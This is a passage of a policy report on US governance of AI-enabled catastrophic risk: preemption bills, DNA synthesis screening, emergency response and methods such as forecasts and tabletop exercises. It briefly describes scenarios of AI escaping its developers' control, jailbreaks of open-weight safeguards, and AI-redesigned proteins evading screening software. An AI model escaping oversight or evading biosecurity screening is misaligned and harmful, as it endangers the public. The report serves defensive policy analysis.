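California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois's SB 315 also requires safety audits. California also passed laws in October that create a way to validate AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring.

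The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply their general laws. State attorneys general could choose to receive federal incident reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

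The sponsors want to avoid rules that differ from state to state. An attack with an AI model would cross state lines, and a developer cannot easily build one model for Illinois and another for Texas. A national rule would also protect people in the many states that have no rules of their own.

But the state laws are fairly uniform so far. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the main duties in the bill's June draft, the Great American AI Act, largely mirror the state laws, so a company could meet most of them with one set of documents. The draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws about how companies build models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) concluded that such sweeping preemption would make it worse than no bill. The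 FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects, but its preemption has no end date.

A more practical problem is that preemption has no delayed start, so it would apparently begin when the president signed the bill. Commerce would have 180 days to set up incident reporting, and the duties to publish a plan and hire an auditor would not start for a year. The first licensed assessments would come later still. In the meantime, developers might be subject to neither the state duties nor the federal ones. A state could argue that its existing law does not impose "new" obligations, but a court would have to settle that. Congress could avoid the problem by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement began.

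Trahan is now revising the bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. This would set a national minimum that states could exceed, so companies could again face rules that differ by state. The revision would also expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

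### Where the bills stand

None of these bills appears to have passed either chamber by early December 2026, and any that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse.

- FRONTIER Act: before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a further referral to the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined bill ready for a floor vote in December, but there is no sign of either.
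- American AI Security Act: before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, less than a month after its introduction.
- Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act: apparently still in committee in the Senate.
- CAISI bill: through the House Science Committee, but with no House vote yet. The June draft also included a Senate bill on AI standards and testing by Todd Young, a Republican, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

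The new Democratic majority in the House should help supporters of binding rules. In September, 107 House Democrats asked the Republican Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards, and from January their party will control the schedule. Gottheimer has said the new Congress could act first on national security and critical infrastructure.

Democrats will still need Republican votes, because their 56 senators are four short of the 60 that most bills need to get past a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans. Trump has preferred voluntary measures, and the Accord says only that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law as the technology develops. The CAISI bill is probably the easiest to pass, because it had unanimous support in committee and imposes no duties on companies.

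## Controls on materials and emergency response

Even if Congress passed all of these bills, an attacker could still use a foreign open-weight model that no American official had reviewed. Controls on materials would still work, because a company that refuses to make dangerous DNA stops the customer whether the plan came from GPT-6 Astra, a Chinese model or a textbook. Medicines and trained emergency crews also help whichever model the attacker used, and they help in accidents and natural outbreaks. A cyberattack needs no special materials, so for networks the last protection is quick recovery.

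### How a DNA company screens an order

Biologists often buy DNA instead of making it. They send a company the sequence they want as a text file and receive the molecules by post. Synthesis screening is the set of checks the company makes before it fills the order. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes the four steps of screening from inside the industry.

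1. An order arrives, with the sequence and the customer's details.
2. Software compares the sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
3. If the software finds a match, staff check who the customer is, where they work and what they want the DNA for.
4. A person decides whether to make the DNA or refuse the order.

Most matches are innocent, because vaccine researchers need pathogen genes too. The third and fourth steps therefore take up most of the staff's time. As an invented example, suppose a company gets 10,000 orders a month, the software flags 1% of them and each flag takes two hours to resolve. If a stricter rule tripled the number of flags, the work would rise from 200 to 600 hours a month, enough for about four full-time reviewers. A competitor that skipped the checks could charge less and deliver sooner,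 and Gammack says this is why responsible companies want binding rules.

### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which showed that someone could obtain a virus without a sample of it. Private companies then started to develop safeguards, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The government issued guidance, including baseline standards in HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), but companies did not have to follow it.

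The Biden administration used research grants to press companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Under a framework published on 29 April 2024, scientists with federal life sciences funding could buy these materials only from companies that screened orders. The companies' obligations were to take effect on 26 April 2025, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told agencies to revise or replace the framework.

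The replacement came 15 months after the order's deadline. In the meantime, the old framework formally remained in place, including a stricter standard that was due to begin on 13 October 2026. That standard required companies to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they do not resemble anything on a government list. Shortly before that date, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this.

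On 5 November 2026 the White House published the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the policy's main requirements.

- Researchers with federal life sciences money must buy from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen orders of 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) or more with software that NIST has verified. They must also verify customers and keep records for at least eight years.
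- Verified screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve.
- New benchtop synthesisers, which are machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

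The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so the policy will not be fully in force until October 2027.

### What the new policy leaves out

The penalties give university biologists and others who want federal grants a strong reason to comply, but someone planning an attack with private money can buy from a supplier that has no certificate. The policy encourages screening of all orders without requiring it.

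According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a summary of a report in *Science*, Kevin Esvelt, the genetic engineer who has tested chatbots for AI companies, hopes the policy will push DNA companies to screen all their customers anyway. He welcomes the policy because it will make DNA harder to misuse, but he worries that someone could split a dangerous sequence among several suppliers, none of which would see enough of it to be suspicious. A central record of flagged orders would help only if each piece were long enough to be flagged. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in use, but does not require them to.

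NIST has to write the standards, maintain the list of sequences, verify the software and test suppliers with simulated attacks. These duties depend on funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that it was uncertain whether the money would arrive.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets out 2030 targets for Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If both targets were barely met and an attacker chose a supplier at random, the chance of detection would be roughly 72%. An attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen would face almost no risk of detection, so Sentinel Bio also aims to keep that information hard to find.

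### AI-redesigned proteins and the screening software

Most screening software checks for similarity to known threats. AI design tools can propose a protein that differs from a known toxin but might still work like it, and the DNA that encodes the new protein may not match any known threat.

In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues published a test of this weakness in *Science*. They used AI tools to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. Two programs did fairly well, but the weakest flagged fewer than a quarter of the sequences. The researchers warned the developers before publication, and three of the four programs were updated. Afterwards the programs flagged on average about 72% of all the altered versions, and about 97% of those most likely to work according to computer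 predictions.

The second figure matters more for safety, since many of the altered proteins would probably do nothing. But nobody made the proteins, so the 97% depends on how accurate the predictions were. The result also covers only one set of design tools at one time. Monrad and colleagues say that AI agents may have made many current screening procedures inadequate unless they are updated. NIST will therefore have to keep repeating these tests, and a program that passes in 2027 should not keep its approval indefinitely.

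### Bills to make screening mandatory

Only Congress can extend the rules to every supplier. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would also create a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools and order a review of gaps in federal authority. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that suppliers would face audits and simulated attacks.

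A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them. NTI wants the sponsors to combine them early in the next Congress, with binding rules within a year, a review every two years and tests against AI-designed sequences.

Support for mandatory screening is unusually broad. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA companies signed an open letter calling for it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies have an interest in the proposal because another industry would pay for it, but that doesn't make it wrong, particularly since the DNA companies are also asking for it.

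An American law could not bind a foreign company that sells only to foreign customers. But *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep access to the American market. It also warns of regulatory capture.

### Pathogens that already exist

Screening does not stop someone from stealing a pathogen or altering one they already have. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government, and their staff must pass security checks. In July 2026 the government also banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could make a biological agent more harmful in certain ways. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) reports that institutions with federal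 life sciences funding must now assess all their proposed and ongoing life sciences research, and that the rules can apply to any biological agent, not just listed pathogens. This broad coverage helps if AI suggests risky experiments with unlisted organisms, but enforcement again relies mainly on the threat of losing grants.

Border controls are weaker. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* says border agents can seize suspicious biological material but lack standard procedures for identifying it. An unlabelled tube of engineered DNA may look like a routine laboratory sample.

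### Chemicals, radioactive sources and nuclear material

Until July 2023, the federal Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme required about 3,200 high-risk sites to protect their chemicals against theft and sabotage. CISA inspected the sites and checked their staff against the terrorist watchlist. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate and the programme's legal authority expired. Congress does not appear to have restored it. CISA still offers voluntary advice, but it can no longer order sites to fix security weaknesses or check new employees against the watchlist.

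AI could help a thief write a convincing cover story for a purchase, or help an intruder find flaws in a plant's control software. It can also quickly pick out the weakest sites from leaked security plans. Such a leak is a realistic concern, because hackers broke into the CISA system that held sites' security assessments in January 2024, though CISA found no evidence that they had taken any data. Restoring the programme would protect against these attackers whether or not they use AI.

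The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and most states issue licences for radioactive sources, and the strongest sources also require background checks on staff and either guards or alarms. In 2022 GAO reported that its investigators had used fake companies and forged licences to buy radioactive material from two American sellers. AI makes convincing forgeries easier to produce, so sellers need to confirm each licence with the regulator that issued it instead of trusting the document. The Energy Department also helps hospitals replace blood irradiators that contain caesium with X-ray machines, which contain no radioactive material.

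AI affects controls on nuclear material less than controls on other materials, and its main effect is probably on the computers that run cameras, alarms and inventories. Physical security can also fail without hacking. In 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium.

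### Detecting a biological attack

If these controls fail, the speed of detection affects how many people doctors can save. Since 2003 the Department of Homeland Security has run BioWatch, a network of air samplers in more than 30 urban areas. Staff collect the filters by hand and laboratories test them for a short list of known agents, so confirmation can take up to 36 hours. Cities plan to give antibiotics to all their residents within 48 hours of a decision to do so. In the worst case, the last residents would get their pills three and a half days after the release. Automatic analysis could shorten this by about a day.

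The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) now wants systems that can also detect unfamiliar threats. In May 2026 it asked companies how AI could combine data from transport, borders, supply chains and farming, according to FedScoop's *DHS seeks information on AI-powered biosurveillance*. In September its Science and Technology Directorate promised "large investments", but officials gave no figure, according to FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026). About 16 detection technologies are being tested in the New York subway, and tests may follow in Austin, Miami and Seattle.

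The directorate also started a three-stage competition with prizes totaling up to $999,990, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS S&T Augurs Major Biosurveillance Investments* (2026). Competitors write software that searches all the genetic material in an environmental sample for known, new or unknown threats. Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026) reports that eight finalists advanced in November, each receiving up to $10,000.

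Software that looks for anything unusual will flag many harmless microbes, because most microbes in a subway are poorly studied. If 30 cities each analysed one sample a day and the software raised a false alarm for 0.1% of samples, officials would face about 11 false alarms a year. Without a quick second test, they might begin to ignore the warnings. The competition addresses the software but not the samplers, the laboratories or the staff who would have to act on a result.

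### Finding out who was responsible

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack. It helps authorities arrest attackers before they strike again and deter governments that might otherwise expect to go undetected. The FBI did not close its investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters until 2010, two years after its suspect died. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

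The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense says methods have improved since then, but the country is still not fully ready to determine who is responsible for the next biological attack, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. The commission also warns that AI might design agents that existing methods cannot trace. Ordinary records may help investigators more than genetics. Suppliers must now keep records of DNA orders for eight years, which could lead investigators to a buyer, and an AI company's logs could show who asked for help. Neither record would exist for an attacker who ran an open-weight model on their own computer and bought nothing from a certified supplier.

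### Treating the victims

The Strategic National Stockpile holds medicines, vaccines and equipment for emergencies, including enough smallpox vaccine for everyone in the country. Nerve agents can kill within minutes, so the government keeps containers of antidotes in or near hospitals, within an hour of about 90% of the population. These supplies work well against the threats planners expected.

A new pathogen would require a new vaccine or drug. The United States authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published in January 2020, which was exceptionally fast. In August 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services cancelled 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, that used mRNA, the technology behind that vaccine. The department cited doubts about safety and effectiveness, but the decision reduced the country's capacity to respond quickly.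 Masks and clean indoor air could protect people while scientists developed a vaccine or drug, because neither depends on knowing the pathogen.

Gronvall calls DNA screening one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparations. Her case for this spending does not depend on how much AI helps attackers, since the same preparations would save lives in a natural pandemic.

### Restoring networks after a cyberattack

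Recovery from a cyberattack depends on having clean backups, spare equipment and staff who can work without computers. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours because they could still operate the switches by hand. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline affected accounting and billing, but the company shut down the pipeline, and fuel deliveries to the East Coast stopped for days. *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), an essay in Small Wars Journal by retired army officer George Franco, suggests that the company had not planned adequately for a manual shutdown and restart.

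Franco also argues that US disaster response is vulnerable because it relies on crews from unaffected regions, while an AI-enabled attack could hit many regions at once. Suppose there are ten specialist teams, and each needs five days to restore a hospital. A team is always available if one hospital is attacked each week, but if attackers disable 60 hospitals on the same day, the last ten wait 25 days for a team to arrive. Franco therefore wants communities to be able to look after themselves for a while, with local stockpiles, trained volunteers and hospitals that can treat mass casualties while their computers are impaired. His essay is an opinion piece without cost estimates, but its point about simultaneous attacks is sound.

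### The three capacities that CNAS recommends

In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Egan, Michaels and Withers argue that the government needs three capacities whatever form the danger takes. These are situational awareness, to detect and understand new AI risks; agile policymaking, to change the rules quickly and in proportion to the threat; and incident response, to contain the damage when something goes wrong. Each capacity should improve the others, for instance when lessons from an incident lead to better rules.

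They found that expertise was concentrated in a few companies, that voluntary information sharing already faced hurdles, and that the administration's AI Action Plan did not specify who had the authority and money to carry it out. A year later, the government has acted on some of their recommendations.

| Capacity | Main recommendations | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and fund it properly; protect whistleblowers; plan for mandatory testing | CAISI has $10 million a year, and the NSA leads on cyber thresholds |
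| Agile policymaking | Set up a working group under the president's science and national security advisers; prepare plans for risk scenarios; report regularly to Congress | A temporary task force under the Director of National Intelligence reports to the president |
| Incident response | Hold regular exercises with companies; update CISA's response playbooks with their help; review incidents afterwards | Voluntary practices exist for control incidents; a review board exists only in a bill |

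The task force is the closest match, but its term ends in February 2027 unless the White House extends it.

### Who would be in charge

Suppose someone releases a pathogen in a large city and uses an AI agent to disable its hospitals' computers on the same day. The FBI, Health and Human Services and CISA would all need to act urgently, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) would organise supplies, and CAISI or the NSA might examine the AI model. A 2003 presidential directive made the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for coordinating the federal response to domestic emergencies, while a 2016 directive divided the response to serious cyber incidents among the Justice Department, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. Neither directive was written for an attack in which investigators, doctors and engineers might all need the same AI company's records within hours.

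Even for a single threat, the division of work among federal agencies has been unclear in practice. In 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services ran an influenza pandemic exercise, Crimson Contagion, and participants were confused about which agency was responsible for what. In March 2020 the administration moved leadership of the COVID-19 response from Health and Human Services to FEMA.

Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the 2024 report on AI and CBRN threats and seems the natural place to plan for such an attack. Its legal authority was due to end in December 2023, and it has depended on short extensions since. The administration's 2026 budget proposed closing the office and distributing its work around the department. It is unclear how far this has gone. The individual programmes could continue after a closure, but nobody below the Secretary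 would be responsible for all the CBRN threats together.

CISA has run two tabletop exercises on AI incidents, in which participants talk through an invented emergency. The first, in June 2024, brought together more than 50 experts from agencies and companies, and the second took place that September. In January 2025, CISA published a guide to sharing information about AI security incidents. Both exercises concerned cybersecurity, so they did not test cooperation with health officials, and both took place before any model could take over AISI's simulated company network. An updated exercise could include a hospital, a DNA supplier and an AI developer, and start with two agencies each believing the other is in charge.

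### Whether general preparedness is enough

Some of the evidence in this section suggests that AI-specific policy may be unnecessary. Vaccines, backups and locked storage for dangerous materials work against every attacker, and they are useful even if AI helps terrorists very little. Rules about models may be obsolete within months and cannot bind foreign developers of open-weight models. On this view, the government should spend any additional money on hospitals instead of on testing AI models.

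For radiological weapons this is largely right, because the main obstacle is getting the material, and AI helps little with that. For the other threats, general measures depend on assumptions that AI can overturn. The screening programs that Wittmann and colleagues tested were a general measure, and the weakest missed most of the redesigned sequences until someone checked it against AI tools. Mutual aid between regions depends on most regions being unaffected. A hospital that plans to repair its software within a month is relying on attackers to take longer than that. Planners need current information about what models can do so that they know when such assumptions have failed.

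Emergency response also comes after people have been hurt. A refusal by a well-protected model, or a report from its developer to the FBI, costs little and may prevent an attack that no stockpile could fully remedy. These safeguards only help against attackers who use such a model, so they cannot replace the other measures. Funding for hospitals and for testing AI models are not close substitutes, and the amounts are very different. CAISI's entire annual budget is about 2% of the value of the vaccine projects that the government cancelled in August 2025.

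## How the options are compared

An official with a fixed budget may have to choose between more staff to test AI models, more inspections of companies that make synthetic DNA, and more backup generators for hospitals. The usual method is cost-benefit analysis, in which an agency estimates a measure's cost and the harm it will prevent, both in dollars, and compares them. This works well for a crash barrier on a dangerous bend, because the agency knows how many cars leave the road there each year and can count again after the barrier is built.

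Estimating likelihood and average harm works much less well for AI-enabled attacks, partly because the worst ones are so rare. If a kind of attack has not happened in 50 years, its annual chance could be one in a million, but it could also be 5%. Even at 5% a year, there is about an 8% chance of seeing no attack in 50 years. Average harm is just as hard to estimate. If 99 attacks in 100 killed ten people each and the other killed a million, the average would be about 10,000 deaths per attack, almost all from the worst case. An analyst who left that case out as too far-fetched would report an average of ten.

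AI capabilities also change faster than agencies can analyse them. The analysis for a major federal rule can take more than a year. In that time, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow almost sixfold at the rate AISI measured in early 2026. Cyberattacks are at least frequent enough to count, but AI helps both attackers and defenders. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes AI's possible effect on the balance between them as significant and difficult to measure.

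Analysts therefore also use other methods, most of which answer narrower questions.

### Expert forecasts

When there are no past cases to count, researchers can ask people to estimate a probability. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) collected estimates from 46 experts in biosecurity or laboratory biology and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting geopolitical events. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% had expertise in both fields.

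For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants then gave new estimates, assuming that AI had reached various milestones and that companies and governments had taken protective measures. The table shows the experts' median answers.

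| Assumption | Annual risk of a human-caused epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards against jailbreaks and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

In the study, the protective measures remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk. But the 0.4% estimate also assumes that frontier model weights stay private and that all major economies require screening. Because it covers all these measures together, it can't be used to judge what a US screening law would achieve alone.

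In the second and third rows, the experts rated an exam score as more alarming than AI's ability to help someone make a virus, which is surprising because the score is only an indirect sign of that ability. The difference may be noise in a small panel, but it suggests that the estimates are rough.

The panel was also wrong about timing. Most participants expected AI to match the best virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey. Taken literally, the experts' answers would put the risk at 1.5% from then on. But when Parry and colleagues later surveyed a panel of 77 people, the median was 0.3% again. The two panels had different members, and the later question also counted epidemics that caused $1 trillion in damage. The milestone may also have seemed less frightening once AI had reached it, which would be a reason to distrust forecasts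 that depend on distant milestones.

A quarter of the later panel's members put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The panel also greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices in the Active Site laboratory trial. Superforecasters came closest, but their median forecast of 16% success for the AI group was still about three times the actual rate. Between them, the two panels underestimated how fast AI would pass exams and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory.

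The panel did respond to evidence. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a result that would raise the median to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in novices' success in the laboratory would only about double the panel's original estimate, presumably because an attacker faces other obstacles too.

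Critics have questioned the evidence behind such estimates. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed earlier studies and found that they were preliminary and often speculative, or had limited and poorly documented methods. Forecasters have had somewhat better evidence since then, mainly from the laboratory trial. But nobody can check their estimates of the epidemic risk soon enough to be useful. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the true annual risk is 0.3%, and still 86% if it is 1.5%.

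### Three emergencies on paper

In scenario analysis, the analyst describes a plausible emergency and works out who would notice it, whom they would tell and what the government could do. This largely avoids the question of how likely the emergency is. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to three scenarios.

1. Loss of control: a company uses an AI system to speed up its own AI research until its staff can no longer follow the work, and the system escapes their control.
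2. Theft: a foreign government steals the weights of a powerful model, probably with an insider's help, before the developer has adequate safeguards.
3. Biological weapons: a company publishes the weights of a model that it believes is safe, and within months someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards.

In the first and third scenarios, the company's own employees notice the danger first. Biden's reporting rule, then in force, covered the results of safety tests, so a company did not have to report an alarming ability that a researcher noticed by chance. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not see why it mattered. In the second and third scenarios, the government can do little once the weights are out, so nearly all the useful measures come earlier.

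More than two years later, most of these gaps are still at least partly open.

| Gap that Wasil and colleagues found | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies need not report dangers they notice outside formal tests | Wider: the federal reporting duty ended in January 2025 |
| Warnings have no clear route to senior officials | Partly closed: a task force committee covers reporting but has published no protocol |
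| No response plans or triggers for particular AI emergencies | Partly closed: voluntary practices exist for control incidents, but no public triggers |
| Too few emergency drills | Partly closed: CISA ran two exercises in 2024, both on cybersecurity |
| Agencies' duties are unclear | Partly closed for cyber threats, open for the others |
| Weak protection of model weights | Partly closed: a June 2026 memorandum calls for voluntary partnerships |
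| No oversight of the release of dangerous open weights | Open |

The assessments in the right-hand column rest on public information, and agencies may have secret plans. But participants at a July 2025 meeting of about 50 experts from government, industry and universities raised some of the same problems. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), they worried that CAISI had too few staff and that officials depended on what companies chose to disclose. The federation proposed "crisis playbooks", step-by-step plans for particular emergencies.

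Some of the gaps would be cheap to close. Wasil and colleagues suggest that officials regularly interview researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps monthly, and that at least one government hotline have staff who can recognise an AI emergency. A handful of people could do both jobs. The interviews would work only if companies allowed them and employees spoke freely, so whistleblower protection matters.

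Scenario analysis cannot show which gap is most urgent, because it doesn't estimate how likely each emergency is. Its conclusions also depend on which scenarios are chosen. The three main scenarios don't include an ordinary AI-assisted criminal attack on a hospital, although that is probably the most likely of these dangers.

### Questions for officials

A decision framework is a fixed set of questions that officials answer before they act. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, a RAND report, provide one for AI systems that can plan and carry out cyberattacks. Their guiding questions cover possible government action in seven areas:

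- work with private companies
- diplomacy
- law enforcement
- finance
- commerce
- the military
- intelligence.

Going through all seven makes it harder to overlook an option that belongs to another agency. For example, if a foreign gang rented American servers and used an AI agent to attack ports, prosecutors could charge the gang's members, the Treasury could freeze their money, the server company could close their accounts, and the military could attack their computers. These steps need different evidence. An indictment usually needs names, but a server company can act on an internet address. One step can also interfere with another. Closing the accounts, for instance, may end the chance to watch the gang.

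Hodgson and colleagues do not claim to know when such AI systems will arrive or exactly what they will do. They recommend more war games, more AI expertise in government, stronger infrastructure and the careful use of AI in cyber defence. These measures are sensible given that uncertainty, because they would be useful even if the attacks came later than expected.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a shorter list of questions for officials to ask anyone who recommends a policy: what kind of risk is involved, who or what the relevant actor is, what evidence the person relies on, what evidence would change their mind, and whether that evidence will arrive before it is too late to act.

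The last two questions are the most useful. Someone who doubts that chatbots help bioterrorists might say that a clear positive result in a new laboratory trial would change their mind. The Active Site trial lasted eight weeks, but METR says the whole project took four people more than a year. By the time another project of that length ended, open-weight models might well have overtaken the models it tested. Officials would then have to act on weaker evidence or choose measures that are worthwhile whatever the trial finds.

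The organisation also suggests tracking a few early-warning indicators and deciding in advance how to respond to them. For example, CISA could announce now that it will shorten its repair deadlines if an open-weight model completes a particular cyber range. This would avoid weeks of argument later, although a badly chosen indicator might trigger the wrong response.

### Tabletop exercises

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with government policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a two-part crisis. First, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government had funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. Then a rival published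 an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the players lost the influence they had had over the first developer.

Several weaknesses appeared in the exercises.

- The players had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one.
- They could not test the model themselves and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks.
- Nobody had assessed how exposed hospitals, power companies and other essential services were, so the players could not decide which to protect first.
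- International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

Participants also found that specific, practical advice for the most exposed organisations was more useful than a general warning or silence. The United States is better placed to test models, because CAISI and the NSA can examine some of them directly. But its officials might also hesitate to act against a developer whose products the Pentagon uses.

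RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26 similar games, played between June 2025 and February 2026. In one scenario, "Cyber Surprise", China develops an AI system that rapidly repairs software flaws. American spies start to lose their access to Chinese networks, and cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telephone companies. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please! about six sessions of this game, reports that players were strikingly willing to escalate. Many wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access before it disappeared, although they did not know whether China had ordered the attacks.

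In July 2026, members of two House committees played US officials in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent simulated attacks on ports, freight railways and utilities, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. The players had to decide which networks to defend first and how closely to work with the companies that run them, as SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* also reports. The exercise may have influenced how those members think about cyber budgets, but it was too small to show which defences work.

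Players most often ask for better plans. In the games described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants wanted a detailed response plan in place before the crisis, faster analysis of AI and cyber incidents, and stronger infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, which covers seven two-hour games, also recommends playbooks. It adds that state and local officials might have to respond first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

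This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because RAND designed most of these games and people who have just struggled through an unfamiliar crisis will naturally want a plan. The players' willingness to escalate is more informative because planners could easily have missed it, though real leaders might be more cautious than players who face no consequences. Organisers could learn more by running the same crisis with two sets of teams, only one of which had agreed thresholds beforehand, and comparing how long they took to act. The published games also focus on cyberattacks, so they help little in comparing measures against biological or chemical threats.

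### Break-even analysis

None of these methods shows whether a particular measure is worth its cost. Break-even analysis tries to answer that question without an exact probability. A measure pays for itself if

annual cost < reduction in annual probability × harm avoided

The analyst works out how large the reduction would have to be, then asks whether the measure could plausibly achieve it.

For example, assume that mandatory DNA screening costs $100 million a year, including the cost to suppliers and the delay to researchers. Assume also that an epidemic kills 100,000 people and that each death counts as a loss of $10 million, for a total of $1 trillion. The benefits of screening would then exceed its cost if it reduced the annual probability of such an epidemic by more than 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000.

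Whether that is plausible depends on the risk without screening. The table uses the median and quartiles from the first survey by Parry and colleagues.

| Annual risk without screening | Expected harm per year | Share of the risk that screening must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (lower quartile) | $50 million | Cannot pay for itself |
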